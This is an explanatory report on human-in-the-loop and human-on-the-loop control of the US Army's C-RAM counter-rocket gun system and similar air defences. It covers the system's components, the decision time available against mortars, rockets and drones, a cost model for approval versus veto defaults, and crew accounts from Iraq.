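# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control in C-RAM and Other Automated Air Defences

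## What C-RAM is and what the two kinds of human control mean

C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, is the US Army's network of radars, warning devices and guns for protecting bases from incoming fire. Radars detect a shell or rocket, computers work out where it will land, loudspeakers warn people to take cover, and a radar-guided 20 mm gun, the land-based Phalanx, tries to destroy the round in the air. This all takes seconds, and militaries have two main ways of keeping a person in charge of a weapon this fast. A human is "in the loop" if someone must approve each shot before the gun fires, and "on the loop" if the gun can fire by itself while someone watches and can stop it.

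One night in Iraq in 2007, Alberto Marcillo, a soldier who had just come off guard duty, woke in a tent to the sound of incoming rounds and explosions. Marcillo wasn't worried until the noise grew louder and closer. Then the Phalanx gun started firing, the alarms went off, and Marcillo dropped to the ground. The next explosions were in the air. Marcillo later became a C-RAM instructor and told this story in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), crediting the gun with saving lives on the base.

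Nobody inside the tent could have told whether a person decided to fire, and published descriptions of C-RAM disagree. Kenney writes of "a human operator certifying the target". Hiatt (2010), in *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*, quotes a battery commander near Baghdad, who said that soldiers process the radar tracks and that the battle captain (the officer running the crew) gives the command to fire if the airspace is clear and the object fits the known pattern of a rocket or mortar round. By contrast, the writer P. W. Singer, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), says the operator of the same system "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it.

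The Army articles draw on people who did the work, but they are public-affairs pieces, and their use of "certify" is ambiguous. It could mean that a soldier presses a button to release the gun, or that the soldier chooses not to press the one that stops it. Human Rights Watch quotes Singer's half-second figure without any measurement to support it. Both descriptions could be true, but of different bases, years or gun settings.

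### In, on and out of the loop

The definitions that most writers on the subject now borrow come from *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They sort robotic weapons by what the human does:

- Human in the loop: the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
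- Human on the loop: the weapon selects targets and uses force by itself, under the eye of an operator who can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects targets and uses force with no human input at all.

The US Defense Department calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

Human Rights Watch's 2012 scheme counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision is so limited that the human is effectively absent. Having a stop button therefore doesn't determine a weapon's class. The organisation classed C-RAM as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous, following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who reserves that word for machines that run a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. The sky over a base is fairly structured, since few things fly like a mortar round, but friendly aircraft use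 it too.

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than any of these weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. A closed loop is a cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on it, and measures again, as a thermostat does. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to give the phrase up, partly because whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and following distance, but in the loop if it also covers steering and the choice to switch cruise control on.

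C-RAM has the same problem. Suppose an officer sets the criteria for a valid target, switches the gun to automatic, and then watches. The officer is on the loop if the loop is a single burst of fire, but in the loop if it is the whole shift. Singer makes a similar point when he places the human's part mainly in the initial programming. Much of the ambiguity goes away if "the loop" always means one engagement, that is, one decision to fire at one target and the shots that follow. But DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. This definition doesn't solve that problem, because a captain would still be in the loop whether they studied each track or pressed the button at every tone.

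### The parts of C-RAM and where they came from

The Army put C-RAM together in a hurry. Harding (2010) recalls in *Base defense a joint effort* that early in the Iraq war, troops under rocket and mortar attack had "mere seconds" to find cover. In June 2004 the coalition's corps headquarters in Iraq urgently requested a defence. Warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun followed at a single base in May, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2006.

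That speed was possible because most of the pieces already existed. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), an entry in its weapons handbook, describes a "system of systems" that joined equipment already in military programmes to two commercial products. The handbook lists seven functions. Five of them correspond to identifiable equipment:

| Function | Equipment | Job |
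| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense | Firefinder and Lightweight Counter Mortar radars | Detect and track the round |
| Command and control | Forward Area Air Defense network and a missile-defence workstation | Combine tracks, predict the flight path, rank targets, cue the gun |
| Warn | Wireless alarm towers | Tell people to take cover |
| Intercept | Land-based Phalanx | Destroy the round in flight |
| Respond | Links to other Army, Marine and Air Force systems | Pass on the launch point so that others can act against it |

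The other two, "shape" and "protect", have no equipment of their own in the handbook.

The gun is a naval weapon on a trailer, with a diesel generator and its own cooling water. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives its top rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute and its magazine as 1,550 rounds. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, puts the average engagement at 300 rounds. At the top rate, that is four seconds of fire, and a full magazine is enough for about five engagements. The land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, so that they don't fall on the base or the people living around it.

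A base can have C-RAM's sensors and alarms without its gun. DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009) follows a night-shift operator near Basra, Private First Class Dustin Clark, who picked up incoming rockets within seconds, tracked them and sounded the general alarm. His section's sergeant said its job was to warn the base and work out where the rockets had come from. Nobody on that shift had to decide whether to shoot. By the time of the Pentagon test office's report, seven bases in Iraq had the sensors and alarms, and only one of them also had the gun. Crews were still using ad hoc tactics that they and the testers had developed in demonstrations and in the field, which may be one reason descriptions of the operator's role differ so much.

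C-RAM is still in use after the end of the war it was developed for. The US embassy in Baghdad used it almost daily against drones in March 2026, according to Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone* (2026).

### Levels of automation

Engineers had separated approving from vetoing well before anyone applied the distinction to C-RAM. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and robots that could do the work alone did not exist. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprogrammes it. In one arrangement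 at MIT, the operator pressed a button and a robot arm worked through a stored list of commands to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The arm continued unless the operator pulled the control stick or pressed stop.

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything and deciding whether to inform the human. Human-in-the-loop control corresponds to level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. Human-on-the-loop control is closest to level 6, where the computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. A mortar round does not allow that much time, so an on-the-loop C-RAM gun fits level 6 only loosely. A later version of the scale, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), fits better because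 it allows the human a restricted time to veto.

In that paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage has its own level of automation. Critics had complained that using a single level for the whole machine was too crude.

C-RAM shows why the split helps. Radars acquire the information. Computers do most of the analysis, but people do some of it. *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009) describes a sergeant who used radar data to work out the type of mortar, its speed and its trajectory. The last stage is automatic once a person or the computer has released the gun. Phalanx uses "closed-loop spotting", in which the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets and the computer corrects the aim. This is a loop in Pedelty's original sense, with no person in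 it. The choice between human approval and human veto arises only at the deciding stage, and Defense Industry Daily notes that Phalanx can fire either autonomously or under manual command. The same gun, with the same radar and ammunition, can therefore be an in-the-loop or an on-the-loop weapon.

"Human in the loop" therefore describes human control at one stage out of four. The battle captain who approves a shot cannot see the shell and judges a track that radars and software have produced. The captain may be able to add knowledge from other sources, especially about friendly aircraft.

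Automating the other stages changes the job left to the human. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". For example, Clark's section had gone months without an attack before the night of the rocket attack.

### Why the default matters

The two roles differ in practice when the person does nothing. The gun holds fire in the authorisation role, where someone must approve each shot, but fires in the supervisory role, where someone monitors and can veto. People who have only seconds will sometimes do nothing because they are still working out what they are looking at, so in the hard cases the default determines whether the gun fires.

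As an invented example, suppose the radars report 1,000 tracks, of which 990 are shells worth shooting at and 10 are something else, such as a friendly helicopter. Suppose also that the person is never wrong but reaches a judgement in time on only 80% of tracks of each kind. With the person in the authorisation role, the gun never fires at the wrong thing but fails to engage 198 shells. With the person in the supervisory role, it engages all 990 shells but also fires at 2 of the 10 other objects.

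Which result is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. On land, failing to fire may be tolerable. The U.S. Army's *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank* explains that the alarm sounds even when the gun doesn't fire, for instance because aircraft are in the area. People can therefore already be under cover when the shell lands, whereas a burst into a friendly helicopter could kill everyone aboard. At sea, failing to fire is probably the worse mistake, because a crew cannot take cover from a missile that is about to hit the ship.

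This example depends most on the assumption that the person is never wrong. Requiring approval protects the helicopter only if the captain in the authorisation role is able and willing to refuse. If the captain approves whatever the computer proposes, the gun fires at all 10 wrong objects, which is worse than the 2 under a slow but careful supervisor. Human Rights Watch raises this worry about C-RAM, calling it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

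Other air defences face the same choice of default, and five of them matter for comparison:

- Phalanx, in its original form, is the US Navy's last-ditch gun against missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. The Navy first installed it on a ship in 1980.
- Patriot is the US Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles.
- Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, which ties radar, computers and missiles together.
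- Iron Dome is Israel's missile defence against short-range rockets and shells. Its computer recommends a response, and an operator must decide almost immediately whether to give the command to fire.
- MANTIS is a German system of six 35 mm guns, which Germany designed to protect its bases in Afghanistan. The operator "only has to monitor" it, in the words of one description that Human Rights Watch found, and the organisation could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. Without that power, the operator would be out of the loop.

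## How many seconds are left for a person to decide

A mortar bomb may spend 25 seconds in the air. The decision window is what remains after subtracting the time the radars take to find the bomb and work out its path, the gun takes to turn, and the bullets take to arrive. Singer put it at half a second for C-RAM. Simple arithmetic gives anything from less than zero to more than a minute, depending mostly on what is coming in and how far away the radar detects it.

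### From launch to interception

Ericson (2007), in *Extended Area Protection & Survivability (EAPS) Gun and Ammunition Design Trade Study*, provides a useful public timeline for guns that might replace the 20 mm Phalanx. Ericson simulated these guns and gave each step of the engagement a delay, but labelled the delays as examples because the real ones depend on the equipment. Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation by the Phalanx manufacturer, lists the steps for Phalanx itself but gives no times.

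The time available starts running at launch, before anyone on the base knows about it. A hill or a row of buildings can hide the first seconds of flight from the radar. *Extended Area Protection and Survivability (EAPS) ATO* (Luciano, 2009), an Army briefing on the same gun programme, lists short flight times, high rates of fire, small size and weak radar reflections among the difficulties with these targets.

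The next step is detection. In Ericson's model, the search radar must collect a set number of measurements before it reports a target, since a single echo could be noise. The model's example delay is 0.5 seconds, but real radars may be slower. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, a news report on Germany's gift of two MANTIS systems to Slovakia, the German system's radar can acquire a target within two seconds and gives 20 to 30 seconds' warning. The warning radar described in Thales' *Ground Alerter 10 (GA10)* covers a radius of 10 km and updates in under a second. If its software needed three measurements of an object, collecting them could take up to two seconds from first to last.

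A tracking radar then follows that one object, repeatedly measuring its direction, distance and speed. Ericson allows 0.25 seconds for this, plus the time the target takes to come within tracking range. The computer also checks at this point that the warhead is lethal.

The computer predicts the point of impact from the track. This works well for a mortar bomb because it has no engine or steering, so the computer can work out its path from its position and velocity, gravity and air resistance. A bomb that will land in an empty field doesn't need to be shot down, so no one has to make a decision about it. Raytheon's data sheet for the land-based Phalanx puts a first version of this check early, when the search radar hands over only targets that threaten the defended area. Ericson puts it later, in the final calculation before firing. The check can exclude a large share of the rounds in an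 attack. Defense Daily reported that three of five rockets fired at Kabul's airfield landed outside it.

The check against friendly aircraft covers both whether the target itself is friendly and whether a friendly aircraft is near the line of fire, which matters even when the target is obviously a mortar bomb. The Pentagon test office, in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, describes a combined picture of air and ground activity that should let commanders attack incoming fire without hitting their own aircraft. Computers can do part of this work. Martin lists "no-engage sectors", directions in which the gun will not fire and which the crew can change as aircraft move. Martin also lists an optional radar for IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. But a missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because its transponder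 may be broken or switched off.

Meanwhile the gun turns toward the target. Raytheon gives the mount a top speed of 2 radians a second and an acceleration of 8 radians per second squared, so from a standstill a quarter turn takes about one second and a half turn a little under two. According to Ericson, a Phalanx bullet leaves the barrel at 1,030 metres a second, so it needs about a second to travel a kilometre. A bomb falling at 150 metres a second moves 150 metres in that time, so the computer must aim ahead of it.

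In Martin's sequence for Phalanx, the fourth step is "recommend fire" and the fifth is "gun fire". The person approves or vetoes firing between the two. Ericson's flow chart has no step for a person.

The gun fires up to 75 bullets a second. Luciano gives a maximum of 400 rounds per engagement, which is a little over five seconds of fire at that rate. Even a well-aimed first burst may miss, so Phalanx uses closed-loop spotting. The radar measures the angle between the bullets and the target as the bullets pass it, and the computer shifts the aim by that amount. At a range of one kilometre, the first measurement comes about a second after the gun opens fire, and the first corrected bullets take roughly another second to arrive. The gun also scatters its bullets on purpose to compensate for pointing errors, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile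 Defense* (2001).

A person can order the gun to cease fire during the burst, but at that range about 75 bullets are already in the air. After an interception or a miss, the computer assesses the result, and Ericson allows 0.25 seconds for this before the gun can shoot again.

### Working out the window

The decision window follows by subtraction:

decision window = flight time − detection − tracking − aiming − shell flight − last useful moment

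"Shell flight" means the flight of the gun's own bullets to the target. The "last useful moment" is the shortest time before impact at which an interception still does any good. The National Research Council rates Phalanx's effectiveness as low inside 500 metres, where only setting off the warhead stops a missile, so the examples below use that distance as the limit.

Boord and Hoffman do much the same calculation for missiles in their textbook *Missile Defense Problem*. They assume that an attacking missile is detected at 56 km and that the defence launches a missile ten seconds later, which flies at the speed of sound. If the attacker also flies at the speed of sound, the two meet about 26 km out. If it flies three times as fast, it covers more than 10 km before the defending missile is launched, and they meet about 11 km out.

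For the three targets that matter most to C-RAM, the sum looks like this:

| | Mortar bomb | Short-range rocket | Slow attack drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed near the base | 150 m/s (assumed) | 300 m/s (assumed) | 50 m/s (assumed) |
| Flight time | 25 s (assumed) | 10 s (assumed) | 100 s from 5 km out (assumed) |
| Detection | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Tracking | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Aiming | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
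| Shell flight over 500 m | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Last useful moment | 3.3 s | 1.7 s | 10 s |
| **Decision window** | **17.9 s** | **4.5 s** | **86.2 s** |

The detection time is Fiorenza's figure for MANTIS, the tracking time is Ericson's example rounded up, and the aiming time is how long a quarter turn takes at Raytheon's speeds. The estimates assume that all three apply to C-RAM and that the gun is close to the point of impact. The mortar's flight time is the middle of Fiorenza's range for warning time. Its speed is roughly consistent with that time, since without air resistance a bomb that stays up for 25 seconds climbs to about 770 metres and comes down at about 120 metres a second, not counting its forward motion. The rocket's figures correspond to a launch from 3 km away. Army Technology notes that fast rockets on low trajectories leave less time for warning than mortar bombs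 do. The drone's time is counted from when it comes into radar view, since it may have taken off hours earlier.

These windows are generous because they assume that the first few bullets destroy the target at the last possible moment. If a whole four-second burst must arrive while the target is still a kilometre away, the mortar window falls to 10 seconds and the drone window to about 72. The rocket window becomes −1.6 seconds, so the gun would fire too late even if no person had to decide. If a hill also hides the mortar bomb for its first five seconds, only 5 seconds remain. The window for the same mortar bomb could therefore be anywhere between 5 and 18 seconds, and a commander who wants a longer one may gain more from moving a radar than from training the crew to react faster.

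In *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009) estimated how long a person needs to decide at the levels of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues had defined. Their mean was 6 seconds for approving a single proposal, with a range of 2 to 12, and 4 seconds for a veto, with a range of 2 to 10. These figures are estimates for ship defence, not measurements. Taken at face value, they would let a person approve a shot at a mortar bomb in most cases and at a drone easily. A rocket would leave too little time for the average approval and barely enough for the average veto.

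A veto is not obviously faster than an approval, since both require the same judgement about the same track. In both roles, the gun can turn towards the target while the person is thinking, which adds perhaps a second to the windows in the table.

More importantly, a person in the authorisation role can use the whole window, up to the last moment at which a shot would still be useful, but a supervisor's window closes when the gun fires, which may be long before that if the gun fires as soon as it is ready. With Ericson's example delays, tracking and the final fire calculation take 0.25 seconds each, so a supervisor who first learned of a target when the search radar reported it would have half a second, provided that the target was already in range. Singer gave the same figure but no working, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, a half-second veto and an 18-second physical window could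 both be true of the same mortar bomb.

Designers could give the supervisor longer to decide by making the gun wait before firing, but this would leave fewer chances to shoot again after a miss.

### Why speed is not the whole explanation

The usual argument for automatic fire is speed. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from a US Navy laboratory, describes ships' last-ditch guns as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The argument is strong for the targets these guns were originally meant to stop. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers ten miles in 16 seconds, according to figures from Andrews and colleagues.

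It is much weaker for slow drones like those C-RAM faced in Baghdad in 2026. A drone flying at 50 metres a second leaves a full minute for judgement if the radar detects it about 3.7 km away. Intercepting it further out makes little difference. An experimental Army gun shot down two drones at just over 1 km and about 1.5 km, according to the U.S. Army's *Army engineers demonstrate anti-drone technology*. Even if a four-second burst had to finish at 1.5 km, a drone detected at 5 km would leave about 61 seconds for judgement.

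The drone leaves less time if it flies low. Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, point out that attackers use terrain to delay detection. Under the table's assumptions, a drone that first appears 2 km away leaves 26 seconds, which is still more than the mortar bomb leaves.

Drones make the judgement itself harder, however. A falling mortar bomb is recognisable by its path, because no friendly aircraft flies like that. A drone has an engine and can turn, so the computer can't use gravity and air resistance to predict where it will land, and it may look on radar like a friendly drone or a small aircraft. Grigoraș and Mușat write that operators can instead use an IFF reply, information from airspace controllers, known hostile traits, or a comparison of the object's position and timing with flight plans.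 Some of these checks take a radio call, but the targets that need the most checking also tend to allow the most time for it.

If there is time to ask a person about a single drone, militaries need another reason to leave that person out. One is that a mistake may seem unlikely to hurt anyone. Defense One (2025) observes that a ship firing without human permission in open water is unlikely to cause a disaster among bystanders, though it could. That argument doesn't apply to a base with helicopters overhead and a city outside the fence. The other main reason is that many drones may attack at once.

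### Several targets at once

If one person must judge *n* targets that arrive together, the time available for each is the window divided by *n*. With five mortar bombs, the person has about 3.6 seconds for each, and with eight, 2.2 seconds. With five rockets, as at Kabul, the person has 0.9 seconds for each. For drones, the time per target stays above 6 seconds until there are fifteen.

The equipment can also follow several targets. *SRCTec to build exportable counter-fire radar*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the Army's AN/TPQ-50 radar as tracking several rounds fired from separate places. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, Watts says that Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Ericson's proposed gun was meant to deal with up to eight targets from one quarter of the sky.

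A gun can shoot at only one target at a time, even if the system is tracking several. A four-second burst, a quarter turn and a quarter-second check on the result add up to about 5.3 seconds per target. This is close to the 6 seconds that Andrews and colleagues allow for a person's approval.

If eight mortar bombs are launched at the same moment, a gun that fires automatically can start four bursts within the table's 18-second window. If a captain approves targets one at a time, at 6 seconds each, the gun can start two. If the captain takes 6 seconds to approve the whole salvo at once, it can start three. Requiring approval therefore means one or two fewer interceptions out of eight, and even the automatic gun does not engage four of the bombs. Martin recommends at least two guns per site, placed so that both can engage. A second gun would make the captain the bottleneck, because the guns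 could then take a new target about every 2.6 seconds.

Against slow drones, the gun's capacity is a tighter limit than the captain's time to decide. If the gun is effective from 2 km (assumed) down to 500 metres, a drone takes 30 seconds to cross that zone, enough for five or six bursts. The magazine also holds enough for about five. A captain with 86 seconds to approve five drones has 17 seconds for each, and can do much of the work before the first one comes into range. Requiring approval would therefore barely reduce the number of drones a single gun could engage. A larger swarm would overwhelm the gun with or without human approval, although the captain would also have to sort through more tracks to choose which five to shoot at.

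Grigoraș and Mușat are more pessimistic about human approval. They say that operators of current anti-drone systems, including the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense network, must analyse each radar track by hand and activate defences one target at a time, which gives a swarm the chance to get through. They want people to keep the authority to identify targets while the machine picks the weapon and engages the target. This division makes sense if identification is the slow and difficult part, but they report no timings for either part.

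Andrews and colleagues simulated missile attacks on a ship with different human delays to estimate how long a person could take to decide. They ran each case 1,000 times and compared the average response time with a goal of 12 seconds and an upper limit of 14. They concluded that a person could have up to 8 seconds in a light or moderate attack but only about 4 seconds in a heavy one, enough for a veto.

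Their results don't really support the second half of that conclusion. In a heavy attack, the average response took 11.1 seconds with a 4-second human delay, 15.1 with 6 seconds and 13.4 with 8 seconds. A longer delay should not produce a faster response, and they attribute the 6-second result to abnormally high charging and transition times in the simulated electronic-warfare equipment. Setting that outlier aside, even the 8-second delay meets the 14-second limit in a heavy attack. It misses the 12-second goal, but they accept an 8-second delay in a light attack, where the average of 12.4 seconds also misses it.

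The model also leaves out the main reason to expect trouble, which is that a person can consider only a limited number of missiles at once. Its missiles queue for the electronic-warfare equipment but never for the person. Making them queue for the person too would probably strengthen the case for a veto in heavy attacks.

### Which default costs less

The better default depends on how many of the tracks are hostile and how bad each kind of mistake is. A simple model shows the trade-off.

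Let *p* be the share of tracks that are not hostile. Let *q* be the chance that the person gives a correct answer in time, and assume that otherwise the person gives no answer. Under approval, losses come from hostile tracks that nobody answered. Under veto, they come from non-hostile tracks that nobody answered. The expected loss per track is therefore:

- approval: (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) × cost of a missed interception
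- veto: (1 − *q*)*p* × cost of a wrongful shot

The factor (1 − *q*) appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A faster crew makes the choice of default matter less, but doesn't change which default is better. If a wrongful shot is *k* times as costly as a missed interception, approval is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*):

| Cost of a wrongful shot, relative to a missed interception | Approval is better when non-hostile tracks exceed |
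| --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

In the earlier invented example, approval led to 198 missed shells and veto led to 2 wrongful shots. If a wrongful shot counts as 100 times as bad as a missed shell, the two methods come out almost equal, with totals of 198 for approval and 200 for veto. If only one track in 1,000 is non-hostile, instead of ten, the expected totals are about 200 for approval and 20 for veto. If 100 are non-hostile, the totals are 180 and 2,000.

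The model depends on the share of non-hostile objects among the tracks that reach the person after the computer has discarded everything it can. For mortar bombs this share may be tiny, since the shape of the path and the predicted impact point exclude nearly everything else. For drones it is probably much higher. Under the model, a veto is then better for mortar bombs and approval is better for drones, and the decision windows support the same choice. A base could use different defaults, letting the gun fire without approval at objects on a ballistic path and requiring approval for anything that can steer.

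If missing an interception at sea is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, human approval is better there only when more than half the tracks are non-hostile.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats every shot as a hit, but C-RAM stopped one of the five rockets at Kabul. If the gun would have hit only half the shells it failed to shoot at, each failure to shoot does half as much harm on average, and the 1% threshold falls to about 0.5%. The same correction applies to wrongful shots, but it is smaller because a helicopter is bigger and slower than a shell and so easier to hit. The model also treats each track separately, so it ignores queues and ammunition. It assumes that people are as likely to answer in time for a friendly helicopter as for a mortar bomb, but they may well take longer over the helicopter because it is the unusual case.

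The largest omission from this comparison is that people can decide wrongly. Mistakes that people would make in either role don't affect the choice between approval and veto, because they add equally to both sides. For example, a captain who mistakes a helicopter for a threat would let the gun fire at it in either role. But the role may change which mistakes people make. If automation bias leads the captain to approve one of the example's ten non-hostile tracks that a supervisor would have vetoed, the loss under approval rises from 198 to 298, compared with 200 under veto.

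## What manuals and crews say the operator does

The US Army restricts distribution of its manual for C-RAM crews, ATP 3-01.60, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar Operations*. Outsiders know about the work mostly from Army reporters who interviewed soldiers and sailors, and from a few officers who wrote about their own deployments. These accounts are fairly good evidence that crews in Iraq approved each engagement in 2009 and 2010. There is less evidence for other years. None of the accounts describes a crew on shift letting the gun fire by itself, although the gun can do so.

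### Who does what in a C-RAM crew

By 2008 one air defence battalion in Iraq had one battery running the guns and another running the warning equipment, according to Klevemann (2008), in *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*. Captain Mike Harrison, who commanded the warning battery, had been a battle captain with the first system in 2005 and 2006, so the battle captain's post is about as old as C-RAM itself. Harrison said the gun battery had to intercept only rounds that would land in a particular gun's defended area.

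In 2005 the Army sent soldiers to Navy bases to learn to use the Phalanx gun, but it later found it more efficient to borrow sailors who already knew the weapon. Brabenec (2009), in *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, describes the first class of these sailors on a ten-week course at an Army post in Oklahoma. Soldiers staffed the engagement operations cell, the control room that oversees the airspace, and sailors ran and maintained the guns. A staff sergeant watched the airspace on a radar monitor while Navy technicians waited for the word to fire. After the cell approved an engagement, the operators at the gun were the "last sets of eyes" checking that the target was not a Coalition aircraft. Tracking and engaging a target from the gun itself was new to the sailors because the Navy doesn't do this.

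In this arrangement either the cell or the gun operator could catch a mistake. A year later, Victory Base, near Baghdad, seems to have worked differently. Hiatt reports that the soldiers took control in the engagement centre and the guns fired remotely. An armed sailor still stood at each gun around the clock, but Hiatt mentions only guarding and troubleshooting, not a final check on the target. If the sailor no longer made that check, the battle captain's crew was the only safeguard against shooting at the wrong thing. The check may also have continued without anyone mentioning it to the reporter.

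According to Hiatt, the crew has between 3 and 30 seconds to work out where a round will land and whether the gun can reach it. First Lieutenant Ernie Young, who held the post of battle captain at Victory Base, said that the radars predicted the point of impact almost immediately after launch and that the crew then took seconds to decide what to do.

According to *Counter-attack System Brings Soldiers, Sailors Together* (Twist, 2010), Sergeant Brandon Breed's team at Joint Base Balad confirmed possible threats, and other sections sounded the warnings. Breed said, "I'm the person that acknowledges the incoming attack." Acknowledging an attack isn't the same as releasing the gun to fire, and Twist doesn't identify who released it.

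Because the work is split between a control room and a gun crew, the two must talk to each other during an attack. A trainer quoted in Army Technology's *C-RAM system* said that this communication was among the hardest parts of certifying a crew.

The gun crew's job was mostly waiting. *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* (Smith, 2022) follows National Guard artillery soldiers who manned the guns at Al Asad Air Base in western Iraq in 2021. They worked 12-hour shifts in teams of two, and knitted or did crossword puzzles to stay awake. Specialist Kristian Kelly called the job babysitting the gun, which meant keeping it loaded and ready. Another soldier said each person worked more than 2,500 hours over nine months. The base faced about 40 threats during the deployment, so a soldier on shift for half of them would have seen about one every 125 hours.

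Early on 5 June 2021, Specialist Corbin Doll was at one of these guns when another gun fired. Doll readied his weapon and then heard "Prepare to engage" over the radio. The targets were two drones, the first that C-RAM had shot down outside training. The crews had practised against a small drone at Fort Sill, but Kelly got the impression there that they would never face one in Iraq.

Drones have since given the control room more to do. Two lieutenant colonels who commanded bases in Iraq describe the work in Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, which draws on more than 170 attacks in Iraq and Syria between August 2023 and April 2024. The battle captain identified each track and then chose among missiles, the gun, lasers and jamming. A team of nine or more people sat together and watched several radars, cleared the airspace, talked to the rest of the base and ran the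 emergency response.

Most tracks appeared too far away for anyone to see the object, so the team identified it from its bearing, altitude, range and speed. For example, only certain aircraft can fly at 30,000 feet, and some objects move too slowly to be a fixed-wing drone. Early versions of the software required up to fourteen mouse clicks to examine a suspicious track and launch something at it. At half a second each, fourteen clicks take seven seconds, not including time to think about the target. That delay is manageable for one drone detected several minutes away, but the two commanders call it a potentially deadly flaw against a swarm.

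### The gun's two modes

Phalanx has two main modes, automatic and manual. On a ship, the crew controls it remotely from a panel. In automatic mode, the computer classifies a track as a threat, fires at it, and assesses whether the target was destroyed. In manual mode, the computer also classifies threats, but it displays a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires the gun.

Manual mode therefore involves more automation than its name suggests, but it still puts the operator in the authorisation role. Automatic mode puts the operator in the supervisory role only if they are watching and can stop the gun in time. Otherwise, the operator is out of the loop.

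The land version offers the same choice. Martin lists "man-in-the-loop", autonomous and integrated operation, and a portable control unit that can sit several kilometres from the gun. The gun can act on a cue from another radar, or it can by itself find, track and engage anything that threatens the defended area. Martin also lists a thermal camera for identifying targets by sight. The Navy added this camera to deal with small boats and slow aircraft, so it may help an operator check a drone, but it is unlikely to help much with a mortar bomb, which is small and arrives in seconds.

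Crews can also change modes during an attack. When too many missiles are coming at a ship, an operator can "flip on the algorithm", in the words of ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The crew then supervises shots instead of approving them, so switching modes is its last real decision about most of the targets.

### Does each shot need approval?

Public descriptions of C-RAM disagree partly because some describe what a crew did and others describe what the equipment can do. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM Proves Counter-Drone Role Against Iranian Drone Attack*, a trade-press article on the defence of the US embassy in Baghdad, describes what the equipment can do.

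| Period and place | Description | Role it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–08, Iraq | Klevemann: a battle captain is in post, but the article doesn't cover who releases the gun | Either |
| 2009, training for Iraq | Brabenec: the cell approves, then the gun operator checks for friendly aircraft | Authorisation |
| 2010, Victory Base | Hiatt: the battle captain gives the command to fire | Authorisation |
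| 2012, training | Kenney: a human operator certifies the target | Either |
| Undated, no place given | Singer: the operator has half a second to veto | Supervisory |
| 2021, Al Asad | Smith: the gun crew hears "Prepare to engage" by radio | Probably authorisation |
| 2023–24, Iraq and Syria | Modern War Institute: the battle captain identifies the track and chooses the weapon | Probably authorisation |
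| 2026, Baghdad | Army Recognition: the system can detect, track and engage autonomously | Either |

The evidence for operator approval is strongest for 2009 and 2010. Brabenec and Hiatt wrote separately, one about the training course and the other about a unit at war, and both describe a gun that fires only after a person approves. Singer's account is second-hand and doesn't specify the base or year. Army Recognition's description adds little, since Martin had already listed autonomous operation in 2007, and the gun's ability to fire by itself doesn't show that the embassy's crew let it do so.

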